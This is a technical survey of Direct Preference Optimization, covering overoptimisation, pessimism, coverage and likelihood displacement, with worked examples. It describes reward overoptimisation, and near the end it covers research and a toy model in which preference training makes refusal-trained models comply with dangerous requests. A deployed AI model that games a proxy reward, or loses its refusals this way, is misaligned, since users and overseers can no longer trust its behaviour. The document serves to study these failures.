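# Direct Preference Optimization and the supervised fine-tuning term as a form of pessimism

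## Overoptimisation and pessimism when preference data are fixed

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on records of which of two answers people preferred. Rafailov and co-authors introduced it in 2023 as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model, a network that scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. DPO replaces both steps with a single loss on the comparisons.

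With both methods, the training objective can keep improving past some point while the answers get worse. In 2024 several groups proposed a simple remedy for DPO, an added supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term that pulls the model towards imitating good answers. They argued that the term should work because it makes DPO pessimistic. In the theory of learning from previously collected data, a pessimistic algorithm discounts whatever the data do not cover.

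### From comparisons to a policy

A language model receives a prompt x and produces a response y. It picks its words partly at random, so one prompt can lead to many responses. We describe the model by π(y|x), the probability that it answers x with y. In reinforcement learning, π is called a policy. Preference training starts from a model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating examples. This starting model is the reference policy, π_ref.

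The training data consist of prompts, two responses to each, and a verdict. The response that won is the chosen response, y_w, and the one that lost is the rejected response, y_l. To get from verdicts to numbers, nearly all of this work relies on a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that a person prefers y to y′ with probability

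P(y ≻ y′ | x) = exp r(x, y) / [exp r(x, y) + exp r(x, y′)] = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function. A lead of 1 in reward means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 1.39 means 80%. Only differences count: adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probability.

Nobody observes the true reward, so developers estimate it by maximum likelihood. They look for the reward function under which the recorded verdicts are most probable:

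r̂ = the r that maximises Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), summed over the dataset.

If one response is preferred to another in 80% of their comparisons, and nothing else constrains the fit, the estimated difference in reward is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The estimate is the same after five comparisons as after five thousand, and this insensitivity to the amount of evidence causes most of the problems described below.

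In the second stage, RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E_π[r̂(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref), with KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

E_π stands for the average over prompts and over responses that π gives to them. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when π and π_ref agree and grows as π moves probability onto responses that π_ref seldom gives. The weight β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the penalty is used in the hope that a policy which stays near π_ref will not exploit the errors in r̂.

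The problem is offline because all the comparisons are collected before training begins, so the learner cannot get human judgments of responses outside the dataset. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats preference training as an offline contextual bandit, a problem with one choice per situation and a fixed record of past choices to learn from.

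Theorists make different assumptions about where the recorded responses come from. Huang and colleagues assume that π_ref produced them all. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that this often doesn't hold in practice. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, contains responses from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, and someone training a small model on it cannot look up the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to its own answers.

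### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means that true quality stalls or falls while the learned objective keeps improving. Measuring true quality takes many human judgements, which are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges, so they could compute the "true" quality of any answer. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of responses, kept a tenth of the pairs for validation, and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a language model against each proxy by reinforcement learning and, separately, by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

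The proxy score went on rising. The gold score rose at first and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score under best-of-n follows

R(d) = d(a − b·d),

with two constants a and b for each proxy. This curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back where it started at d = a/b. (Under reinforcement learning log d takes the place of the second d.) They settled on the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and only afterwards ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, where it still held, so it has passed a real test. Larger proxies and more comparisons both gave better gold scores.

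Gao and colleagues also tested a KL penalty as a remedy for overoptimisation, but it did not help in their set-up. At any given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was the same with the penalty as without it, so a larger penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. They also acknowledge a broader limitation, which is that the experiment uses a gold model in place of human judgement and so leaves out any gap between the labels and what people actually want.

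If the proxy were equal to the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, some of the selection would be wasted on lucky noise, but the gold score would still rise with the proxy score. Because the gold score instead falls, Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those on which the proxy was trained. In their example, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the proxy scores them higher without limit, even at lengths where the extra words no longer help.

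Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model to measure how much more data helps. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score they could reach grew roughly linearly with √(log M), which rises by only about 40% over that five-hundredfold increase in data. The fit is close (R² of 0.97 to 0.99 with noiseless labels, around 0.95 with noisy ones), but a plain logarithm fits almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and left policy training to later work.

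Overoptimisation differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on fresh examples from the same source, so a held-out test set exposes the problem. A reward model can pass that test and still mislead, because held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, whereas optimisation moves the policy towards responses which that source rarely or never produced. Huang and colleagues call overoptimisation a counterfactual phenomenon because the dataset contains no judgements of the responses the policy would now give. In support, they cite the finding that fresh feedback during training reduces the problem. Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues found that four passes over the same comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

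Aouad and colleagues model the extreme case, in which every response has an independent reward. A response that appears in no comparison then has the expected reward of an average response, whatever the data contain. Real reward models do generalise from one response to another, so the problem is rarely this severe. Held-out loss is also of some use, since Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimisation.

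### Pessimism

Huang and colleagues ask whether the preference data lack information about some responses, so that no method can avoid the problem, or whether existing methods use the available information poorly. Work on offline reinforcement learning from around 2020 favours the second explanation, at least in part, and suggests pessimism as a remedy, which means judging each policy by the worst reward consistent with the data.

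Suppose people have compared each of two responses, A and B, with the same third response to a prompt. A won 280 of 400 comparisons, or 70%, and B won 4 of 5, or 80%. Maximum likelihood estimates that A's reward is 0.85 higher than the third response's and B's is 1.39 higher, so a policy that maximises the fitted reward will answer with B. A pessimist also accounts for the uncertainty in the two win rates. The standard error of a win rate p after n comparisons is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 0.023 for A and 0.179 for B. Subtracting two standard errors from each win rate leaves about 0.65 for A and 0.44 for B, so the pessimist answers with A.

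B may of course be the better response. The pessimist gives up that chance because the evidence for it is four wins. (With only five comparisons the standard error is itself a crude guide. A more careful bound, described below, makes the gap wider.)

A learner that picks the option with the highest estimate regularly goes wrong, even though each estimate is right on average. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) explain why in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, using a case in which every option is worth exactly zero. The estimates scatter around zero, most widely for the options with the fewest observations. The highest estimate is therefore nearly always too high, and it tends to belong to an option with few observations. The choice and the error come from the same data, and Jin and colleagues call the resulting link a spurious correlation. They distinguish it from intrinsic uncertainty,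 the lack of information about the best policy, which no algorithm can remove.

A penalty removes the spurious part. Let r̂(y) be the estimated reward of y, and let b(y) be a margin large enough that the true reward r(y) lies within b(y) of the estimate for every response. The pessimist picks the ŷ with the highest r̂(y) − b(y). Then, for any other response y,

r(ŷ) ≥ r̂(ŷ) − b(ŷ) ≥ r̂(y) − b(y) ≥ r(y) − 2b(y).

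The first and last steps use the margin, and the middle step uses the rule of choice. So the pessimist's choice is worse than y by at most 2b(y), which depends only on the margin of y itself, however badly the data cover everything else. Jin and colleagues prove the same for sequential decisions.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this matters when the learner sees rewards directly, on a scale from 0 to 1. They show that for any dataset of at least 500 observations there is a problem in which the best option supplies about nine tenths of the data and the highest-estimate rule still loses almost 0.3 on average. Their pessimistic rule subtracts √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n)) from each estimate, where k is the number of options, n the number of observations of the option in question, and δ the tolerated chance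 of error. On the same problem, its loss shrinks roughly as 1/√N for N observations. For A and B above, with δ = 0.05, this penalty gives lower bounds of 0.63 and 0.14.

Their analysis also shows a limit to pessimism. When the best option accounts for more than half the data, a learner does better than it would with pessimism by ignoring the rewards and copying the most common choice. As the weight on the penalty grows without bound, the pessimistic rule becomes this copying rule. Adding an SFT term to a preference loss likewise combines imitation with the pursuit of reward.

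### Coverage and the two kinds of guarantee

With two responses one can count comparisons. For a policy that spreads its probability over countless responses, theorists use a coverage coefficient, which measures how far the policy's responses lie from those in the data. Huang and colleagues, with π_ref as the source of the data, define it as

C = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

The reference policy has C = 1. A policy that always gives the same response has C equal to one over that response's probability under π_ref, so C is 2 if the probability is 0.5 and 200 if it is 0.005. A thousand draws from π_ref would include the first response about 500 times and the second about five times. The KL divergences of these two policies from π_ref are ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and ln 200 ≈ 5.3, so a hundredfold difference in C produces less than an eightfold difference in the penalty.

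Rashidinejad and colleagues use the maximum of the ratio, while Huang and colleagues use its average. The two are equal for a policy that always gives the same response, but for a policy that chooses each of the two responses above with equal probability, the average is 50.5 and the maximum is 100.

C grows quickly with the length of the text. If π_ref gives each of the 100 tokens in an answer a probability of 0.9, the policy that always returns this answer has C of about 38,000. Well-covered policies shift weight among many answers. For example, a policy that drops the worst answers, which together make up half of π_ref's probability, and keeps the rest in proportion has C = 2.

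The coefficient determines how much data a guarantee requires. In the setting of Rashidinejad and colleagues, the pessimistic rule falls short of a target policy by at most about √(C/N), ignoring logarithmic factors, where C is the target's coefficient and N is the number of samples. Matching a target with C = 200 as closely as one with C = 2 therefore takes a hundred times as much data. A guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the target policy is called single-policy concentrability. Under all-policy concentrability, the required amount of data grows with the largest C of any policy the learner could output.

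Suppose a learner can choose between the two fixed-response policies above, and the well-covered one is better. The relevant coefficient is 2 under a single-policy guarantee and 200 under an all-policy guarantee. The second is larger because the learner could choose the rare response after it wins a few comparisons by chance, and only enough data on that response would rule this out.

This is why Huang and colleagues treat single-policy concentrability as a certificate of robustness to overoptimisation. A learner that overoptimises favours responses with high estimates where the data are thin, and ends up worse than some policy the data cover well. The guarantee limits this loss relative to every comparison policy at once, including π_ref, for which C = 1, so with enough data the trained policy cannot be much worse than π_ref. The bound holds only up to constants and with enough comparisons,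 and it does not ensure that the learner will find excellent responses that the data barely contain. Standard RLHF and DPO lack this guarantee even in a simple case. Huang and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu and co-authors that, for policies of a linear form, the performance of both methods scales with all-policy concentrability.

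## The DPO objective and what it leaves undetermined

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) avoids the need for a separate reward model by using the closed-form solution to the objective J(π) to rewrite the reward in terms of the policy.

### The derivation

Take one prompt x and any reward function r. The objective is

J(π) = E_π[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

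Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

E_π[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β] = E_π[log(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)))].

The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution over responses. It is never negative, but it adds up to

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

instead of 1. Dividing it by Z(x) gives a proper distribution,

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

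and the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π‖π_r) − log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence is zero only when its two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore π_r.

The best policy takes the reference policy and reweights each response by an exponential function of its reward. For two responses, the ratio of their probabilities changes by a factor of exp((r(x, y) − r(x, y′))/β). If one response is preferred to another in 80% of comparisons, its reward is higher by 1.39. At β = 0.1, the default in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, its probability relative to the other response grows by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million.

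Nobody can compute π_r directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens. But the equation can also be solved for the reward. Taking logarithms gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels:

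P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β log(π_r(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x))).

The probability of a verdict now depends on the optimal policy and the reference policy, with no separate reward. The last step is to put the model in training, π_θ, in the place of π_r (θ stands for its parameters) and to fit it by maximum likelihood, as RLHF fits its reward model. This gives the DPO loss:

L_DPO(θ) = −E[log σ(r̂_θ(x, y_w) − r̂_θ(x, y_l))], with r̂_θ(x, y) = β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

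where E is the average over the recorded comparisons. The quantity r̂_θ is the implicit reward. DPO is thus ordinary reward fitting with an unusual reward function, one that developers compute from the probabilities of two language models. Training requires no new responses, only the probabilities of the recorded ones.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that restricting the reward to this form loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. Each family of equivalent rewards contains exactly one of the form β log(π/π_ref), the one for which Z(x) = 1. The proof assumes that π_ref gives every response a positive probability.

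DPO also worked in practice. Rafailov and colleagues trained models of up to 6 billion parameters and used GPT-4 as the judge on two of their three tasks. DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm then standard in RLHF.

### The gradient

Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, which is

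∇L_DPO = −β E[σ(r̂_θ(x, y_l) − r̂_θ(x, y_w)) · (∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x))].

The difference in the last bracket is the direction that raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The sigmoid in front of it weights each pair by the probability, under the implicit reward, that the rejected response is preferred. At the start of training π_θ equals π_ref, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Later, a pair that the model ranks correctly by a margin of 3 has a weight of 0.05, and one that it ranks wrongly by the same margin has a weight of 0.95, so training concentrates on the pairs it ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

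In the gradient, β scales the step outside the sigmoid and also enters the sigmoid through the implicit reward, where it sets how far apart the two log-ratios log(π_θ/π_ref) must be before the weight becomes small. At β = 0.1, an implicit reward margin of 3 requires a gap of 30 between the log-ratios, so the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's must grow to about 10¹³ times its value under π_ref.

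The weight shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. If a pair occurs once in the data, the chosen response has won 100% of the comparisons, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of its margin over the rejected response is infinite. The loss on that pair keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of β. If the model is flexible enough, the margin stops growing only when training ends or when the gradients from other pairs counteract it.

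### One margin, two probabilities

The DPO loss depends on the policy only through the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. If the log-probabilities of both responses rise or fall by the same amount, the loss stays the same. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination.

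Consider one pair with β = 0.1. At the start both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio of the chosen response is −2 and that of the rejected response is −7. The difference is 5, the margin in implicit reward is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.474. By this measure training has gone well. Yet the chosen response is now e² ≈ 7.4 times less likely than it was under the reference policy. Other outcomes give exactly the same loss:

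| Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Chosen response | Rejected response | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −3 | 7.4 times more likely | 20 times less likely | 0.474 |
| 0 | −5 | unchanged | 148 times less likely | 0.474 |
| −2 | −7 | 7.4 times less likely | 1,097 times less likely | 0.474 |
| −20 | −25 | 485 million times less likely | 72 billion times less likely | 0.474 |

The gradient weight is also the same in every row (0.378), so it doesn't show whether the chosen response's probability is falling toward zero. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes the problem as one equation with two unknowns. The solutions form a line, along which the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses can rise together, fall together, or both collapse to zero.

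When both responses have small probabilities, it is easier to widen the margin by lowering the rejected response's probability than by raising the chosen one's. Suppose each response has a probability of 0.01. Lowering the rejected response's probability by 0.009 widens the gap between the log-probabilities by 2.30, while raising the chosen response's probability by the same amount widens it by only 0.64. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) attributes the rejected response's tendency to dominate the optimisation to this curvature of the logarithm.

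Because the margin is relative to π_ref, a low loss does not even imply that the model prefers the chosen response. If the reference policy makes the rejected response e⁸ ≈ 3,000 times more likely than the chosen one, the training described above leaves it e³ ≈ 20 times more likely. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this observation correctly in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They also conclude that DPO and RLHF share an objective only if the optimal RLHF policy itself prefers every chosen response, which seems too strong. The substitution in the derivation is algebra and holds whichever response the optimal policy prefers. To separate the two objectives, they treat DPO as pushing every recorded margin upwards, as though the chosen response were certain to win, although under the Bradley–Terry model it sometimes loses. They also acknowledge that when the reference policy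 favours the rejected response this strongly, RLHF would keep the wrong order too, because the KL penalty outweighs the reward.

### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to 1, so any probability the recorded responses lose must go to other responses. If the chosen and rejected responses both start at 0.01, they fall to 0.00135 and 0.00001 in the third row of the table, and the other responses together rise from 0.98 to 0.9986.

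The DPO loss does not determine which unrecorded responses gain probability. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove this in general form in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. If a policy minimises the loss, so does any policy obtained by multiplying the probabilities of all recorded responses to a prompt by the same factor and distributing the remaining probability over the unrecorded responses in any way.

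The RLHF objective does not allow this freedom. For example, π_ref might give a probability of e^(−50) to an unrecorded response, such as a string of nonsense. A policy could put 99% of its probability on that string and divide the probability of every other response by 100. Its DPO loss would equal that of π_ref, because the log-ratios of the recorded responses would all shift by the same amount. But its KL divergence from π_ref would be about 49. At β = 0.1, that is a penalty of 4.9 units of reward, about three and a half times the reward gap implied by an 80% win rate. The policy would score higher than π_ref under the RLHF objective only if the fitted reward of the nonsense were high enough to offset this penalty.

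DPO comes from an objective with a KL penalty, so it may seem odd that the penalty no longer prevents this. Guo and colleagues trace the reason by splitting the loss in two. For a single pair, let p be the share of comparisons that y wins against y′, and let u be the difference between their implicit rewards. The average loss is then

−p log σ(u) − (1 − p) log σ(−u) = −(p − ½)u + KL(½‖σ(u)) + log 2,

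where KL(½‖σ(u)) is the divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability σ(u). The term −(p − ½)u favours the response that wins more often. The divergence pulls u back towards zero, and zero is the value it has under π_ref. If the pairs covered every possible response, the divergence would vanish only for π = π_ref, so it would tie the whole policy to the reference. In practice DPO computes it only for the recorded pairs, where it restrains the difference between two responses and nothing else.

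The divergence doesn't depend on verdicts, so in principle one could compute it for any responses. Guo and colleagues show that when it covers all responses, any optimum gives every response without comparisons the same ratio of policy probability to probability under π_ref. Responses that tend to win have a higher ratio, and responses that tend to lose have a lower one. The underdetermination thus arises because DPO applies the divergence only to responses that appear in comparisons.

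The effect of a training run depends on the model. If each response had its own adjustable score, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores, a small step on one pair would raise the score of the chosen response, lower that of the rejected one and leave the others unchanged, so the chosen response would become more likely. In a language model, however, the same parameters determine the probabilities of all responses. When Kim and colleagues took one step on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely and most others barely changed, but a response similar in meaning to the chosen one became noticeably more likely. After a step on many pairs at once, many chosen responses became less likely, which Kim and colleagues attribute partly to such correlations between responses.

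Guo and colleagues suggest that the drift tends to be downwards because of forgetting. After supervised fine-tuning, the recorded responses are far more likely than meaningless text. Continued training can make them less likely as the model forgets, and once the margin between preferred and rejected responses is wide, the DPO loss does almost nothing to reverse this.

According to a theorem in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the probability may flow to responses that were already likely at the start. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports a related finding, known as the squeezing effect, in which training lowers the probability of every output except the model's most confident one. This can happen once the rejected response has diverged from the chosen one, because only the downward push then acts on the next token. Pushing an unlikely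 token further down raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely token gains the most.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) finds a different destination for the probability by analyzing a simple model that ignores word order and uses only token counts. In this model, DPO moves probability away from the chosen response and towards sequences made up entirely of the tokens that most distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one. If the chosen response differs mainly by an extra "certainly", the probability moves towards "certainly" repeated for the full length of the sequence. Early stopping only partly helps, because pairs with similar responses may reach this state while the model still underfits pairs that differ more.

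Real language models are much richer than this, so the result proves only that such an outcome is possible. The DPO loss does not distinguish between the answers a model already favours, which may be good, and strings of repeated tokens.

### What the equivalence with RLHF requires

Rafailov and colleagues derive π_r for an unrestricted policy class, which contains every assignment of probabilities to responses. A neural network with a fixed number of parameters cannot represent all of them. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) work out the consequences in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. Each parameter setting yields one implicit reward function, and these functions are a small part of all possible rewards. If they include the true reward, DPO will find it given enough data. Otherwise, DPO settles on the function whose predicted preferences come closest to the true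 ones, giving more weight to pairs with more comparisons.

The result then depends on which pairs people compared most often. Gopalan and colleagues construct a case with three responses in which DPO, even with unlimited and perfectly labelled data, produces a policy with a lower average reward than the reference policy. Their analysis assumes a large β, so that the policy stays near π_ref. Maximising J with the true reward cannot lower the average reward in this way. The reference policy has a KL penalty of zero, so any policy that scores at least as well on J must have at least as high an average reward.

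Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare RLHF and DPO under unlimited data and perfect optimisation. The two methods perform equally well when the reward model can express the true reward and the language model can express the optimal policy. If only the language model is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes strictly better, since it can learn the exact reward and then pick the best policy available. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO has the advantage. When both are too limited, either method can do better. A limited policy class is therefore a reason to doubt that the two methods are equivalent, though it doesn't always make DPO the worse choice.

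With limited data, the two methods can differ even if both models are expressive enough. Shi and colleagues describe a task in which the reward depends on only k of d features. DPO's error shrinks no faster than d/n, where n is the number of comparisons, while a reward model fitted with a limit on how many features it uses has an error of about (k log d)/n. For d = 10,000 and k = 10, these rates are 10,000/n and 92/n, ignoring constants.

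A more basic difficulty is that a finite dataset contains no comparisons for most responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that the DPO objective contains no explicit signal to raise the probability of an excellent response that is absent from the dataset. The implicit reward of such a response still changes during training, because it depends on the same parameters as the rewards of the recorded responses, but no comparison has checked this extrapolation. RLHF also extrapolates, through its reward model, whereas in DPO the language model itself extrapolates, and the result directly determines what it generates.

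When the model that generated the recorded responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend creating the reference policy, π_ref, by supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses before DPO. This brings π_ref closer to the model that generated the data, but the DPO loss has no term to keep the chosen responses likely.

### No allowance for uncertainty

Every step of the derivation treats the reward as known. The formula for π_r holds for any r, and DPO in effect substitutes the maximum-likelihood estimate for r, however few comparisons that estimate is based on. Barla and colleagues likewise criticize both RLHF and DPO for treating the estimate as if it were perfect.

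In the previous section's example, response B has a fitted reward 0.54 higher than response A's because of four wins. A policy flexible enough to match these estimates exactly at β = 0.1 multiplies the probability of B relative to A by about 219. A larger β reduces this factor (to 1.7 at β = 1), but it shrinks changes based on solid evidence just as much as changes based on four lucky wins.

The KL penalty can serve as an allowance of this kind when π_ref produced the data, since responses that are rare under π_ref then have few comparisons. Huang and colleagues argue that the penalty is too weak, because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. Rafailov and colleagues left open how overoptimisation would appear in DPO, but asked whether a slight drop in win rate late in one of their dialogue runs was an instance of it.

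## How overoptimisation appears in DPO

Discussions of overoptimisation often conflate three problems that can occur during DPO training: the answers get worse as the policy moves away from π_ref, the chosen responses lose probability, and the loss on held-out comparisons stops tracking answer quality. Only the first is overoptimisation as defined earlier. The other two often accompany it, but both can also occur while the answers are improving.

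DPO optimises its loss directly, without a separate reward model whose score could keep rising as quality falls. Researchers therefore plot quality, usually measured by a judge's win rate, against the KL divergence from π_ref or against training time.

### Quality and distance from the reference policy

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) looked for overoptimisation in Pythia, a family of research models from 2023. The team, which included some of DPO's inventors, fine-tuned models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on summaries of Reddit posts, then trained each for one epoch (a single pass) on 92,000 comparisons of such summaries.

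They tried three losses, each a function of the margin in implicit reward between the chosen and the rejected response. DPO uses −log σ(margin). IPO uses the squared distance between the margin and a fixed target, so it also penalises margins that grow too wide. SLiC uses max(0, 1 − margin), which is zero once the margin reaches 1. They tried seven values of β for each loss and model size, then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

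With all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Within single runs where β allowed a large divergence, the models did best after about a quarter of the epoch, or about 23,000 comparisons, and then got worse while the divergence kept growing.

The decline within a run is better evidence of overoptimisation than the differences between runs with different values of β. Each β defines a different objective, so those differences show only that a looser penalty can hurt. Within a run the objective stays the same, and during the first epoch the model sees each preference pair for the first time, so memorising repeated pairs cannot explain a decline there.

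Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues had found this formula for reinforcement learning. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n sampling is also a quadratic in d, so the data support a win rate that rises and then falls but don't determine the exact shape of the curve.

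At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model moved further from π_ref than the larger ones and began to overoptimise almost at once. IPO was less prone to overoptimisation than DPO, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or none. SLiC did about as badly as DPO, even though its loss stops rewarding a wider margin on a pair once the margin is wide enough, while the DPO loss always rewards a wider one. This difference makes it unlikely that the DPO loss's unlimited reward for wider margins is the whole cause of overoptimisation.

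Length alone does not explain overoptimisation in DPO. DPO is known to exploit people's preference for longer answers, so Rafailov and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a correction for length. Performance still rose and then fell, and the correction may even have made the decline worse. They saw similar trends with DPO and SLiC on another model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and on dialogue data.

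These models were small even in 2024, and the team lacked the computing power to test larger ones. Two studies from 2026 found the decline again in somewhat stronger models. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries with β = 0.01. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. The DPO model won 51.8% of comparisons against the starting model after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Ordinary overfitting may account for part of this decline, since the later epochs repeat the same comparisons.

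Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained models to refuse harmful requests. With Llama-3.1-8B, answer quality under DPO collapsed at β = 0.01. They cite earlier work in which DPO did best near β = 0.1 and worse at 0.01 and 1. Both 2026 papers propose a competitor to DPO, and Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned only their own method, leaving DPO at its default settings. This could exaggerate the gap, but it hardly explains a collapse. The worst results in both papers come from a very weak penalty, which is a fairer reason for caution.

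### Held-out loss

Held-out loss is a poor guide to when to stop DPO training, although developers usually rely on it when training a classifier. Rafailov and colleagues compared each model's win rate with the share of pairs that its implicit reward ranked correctly. For DPO and SLiC they found little or no correlation. For IPO they found a weak positive correlation, but it vanished among models of the same size, because it came from larger models doing better on both measures. The loss predicted win rate no better than the ranking accuracy did.

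As with reward models, held-out comparisons contain only recorded responses, not the ones the current policy writes. To choose β or a stopping point, a developer therefore has to generate new responses and have them judged, which offline training was supposed to avoid.

### Likelihood displacement

Likelihood displacement is the fall in the probability of chosen responses during preference training. As the previous section showed, the DPO loss permits this as long as the probability of rejected responses falls further, but that alone does not explain why it happens so often.

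Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Developers often create π_ref by fine-tuning on the chosen responses, so these are roughly what π_ref itself would write. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues point out, the average log-ratio of the chosen responses is approximately

E_π_ref[log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] = −KL(π_ref‖π_θ),

which is zero at the start and negative after any change to the policy. Suppose π_ref gives each of two answers with probability 0.5, and training rightly moves the better one to 0.9. The average log-ratio falls to ½ ln 1.8 + ½ ln 0.2 = −0.51, although the policy has improved. This argument concerns the average, however, and leaves room for many individual responses to rise.

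Kim and colleagues prove that a small step on the DPO loss raises a response's probability if the response wins a larger share of its comparisons than the current model implies, and lowers it if the response wins a smaller share. At the start of training, the model implies a share of one half, so any response that wins most of its comparisons should become more likely. But their formula includes only the response's own gradient. If chosen responses become less likely from the start, it must be because responses affect one another's probabilities through the shared parameters.

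Such influence is strongest between similar texts. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin et al., 2024) found that displacement arises when the chosen and rejected responses resemble each other. A similarity score computed from the model's internal representations of the two responses identified the pairs that caused the problem. In the worst cases, probability shifted to responses with the opposite meaning, and models trained to refuse unsafe prompts became less likely to refuse them.

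A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has one adjustable parameter t and three possible answers to a dangerous request. It gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(t·v), where v is −3 for a curt refusal, −2 for a polite refusal and +3 for compliance. At t = −1 the model almost always refuses: 73% of the time curtly and 27% politely. The training data rank the polite refusal above the curt one. The log of their probability ratio is t, so the DPO loss falls whenever t rises. At t = 0.5 the polite refusal is more likely than the curt one, by 7% to 4%, but the model now complies 88% of the time. A real model has billions of parameters and can usually separate the two refusals in other ways, but it has fewer ways to do so when their representations are more alike.

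A different account begins with the push against rejected responses. Ren and Sutherland (2024) described how one training step on an example x changes the model's predictions for another input x′. As restated in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), their approximation for a single token is

Δ log π(y|x′) ≈ −s · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y),

where s is the step size. G is the direction in which the loss on x pushes the scores of the tokens, K measures how strongly the parameters link x and x′, and A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability, given that all probabilities must add up to 1.

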